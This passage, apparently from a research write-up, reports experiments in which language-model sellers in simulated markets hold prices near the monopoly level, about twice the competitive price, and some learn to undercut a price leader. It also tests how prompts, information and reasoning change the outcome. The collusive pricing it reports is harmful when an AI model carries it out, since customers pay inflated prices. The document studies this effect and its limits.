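| 5 | 0.269 | 0.256 | Model |

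After period 5, the model returns to 0.36 and the cycle starts again. In this example, the model earns 60% of a monopolist's profit and the rule earns 11%, close to the 58% and 11% in the experiment. Customers pay about 0.28 on average, more than twice the highest Nash price.

The rule looks as competitive as a seller can be, but its rival effectively sets its price. Xu's Q-learner also led a similar rule to raise its price to the monopoly level. Unlike in Lee's markets, the leader here took 84% of the total profit, because it could predict the rule's next price and undercut it. Lee warns that a law holding the price leader liable would penalize the firm that gained least from the high price, but in this market the leader gained most.

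A language model could also profit from a rival's high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini 3 Flash sellers that received different information. The first saw every price from the previous 100 periods and chose a single price. The second saw a summary of how each price had performed and returned a probability for each price it might charge. When both could see their rival's prices, the first seller charged 0.36 in each of the final 100 periods. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time, taking every customer when it did. It earned two-thirds of the profit, and the market price stayed at 0.356.

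Hiding the first seller's prices from the second did not restore competition. The second seller could tell from its own sales that high prices still worked, so it raised and lowered its prices along with its rival. The market price averaged 0.26 in the last 100 periods, lower than before but still about twice the highest Nash price.

A competitor that learned faster did bring the price down. In each period, this program used its rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. It stayed one or two steps below the model's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the model stopped returning to the maximum, and both prices fell to about 0.19. That is still above the Nash level, but it is a rare case of one persistent competitor lowering a high price that had already lasted for some time. The undercutting rule did not manage this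 because it raised its price again whenever the model reset.

Final prices in the three-seller markets also depended on which sellers took part. Three sellers with full histories charged an average of 0.26 near the end. When a seller with summaries replaced one of them, the price ended at about the Nash level. But the new seller earned only about 5% of the profit, and the other two did most of the undercutting. Four sellers with full histories settled at the maximum of 0.36, so adding sellers did not guarantee competition.

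Each of these results comes from one run, and the price in the market with three full-history sellers swung between about 0.11 and 0.35 before the run ended. The results show that language models can raise prices and that some rivals can lower them, but not how often either happens.

### Cheap models and one prompt

Lee concludes that collusion is "a property of the model", but the experiment used only one prompt and one way of presenting past prices. Bichler and colleagues kept the same model and changed that presentation. In a two-seller version of Lee's market, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price rise above Nash, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. When they made both changes and had sellers choose probabilities every 50 periods instead of one price each period, the price was only 13% of the way from Nash to monopoly. Each setting had five runs, so the exact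 effects are uncertain, but they are large enough to suggest that a different setup could change Lee's ranking of the four models.

The ranking may also not apply to stronger models. Lee used the cheapest available versions, and GPT-5 nano's drifting prices look more like a failure to find a profitable price than a deliberate strategy. More capable models with more time to reason might avoid that failure, but they might also find the joint-monopoly price more reliably or learn to exploit a leader by undercutting it more deeply.

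Bichler and colleagues ran a few tests with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, in the market for identical goods. Without reasoning, a seller with a full history and one with a summary both charged 0.36 in almost every period and split the profit. With medium reasoning, the price near the end was still 0.34, but the seller with the full history took 96% of the profit. When two full-history sellers both used reasoning, they took turns undercutting each other and restoring the high price, and the price averaged 0.29. These are again single runs, but extra reasoning did not bring the price close to the Nash level in any of them.
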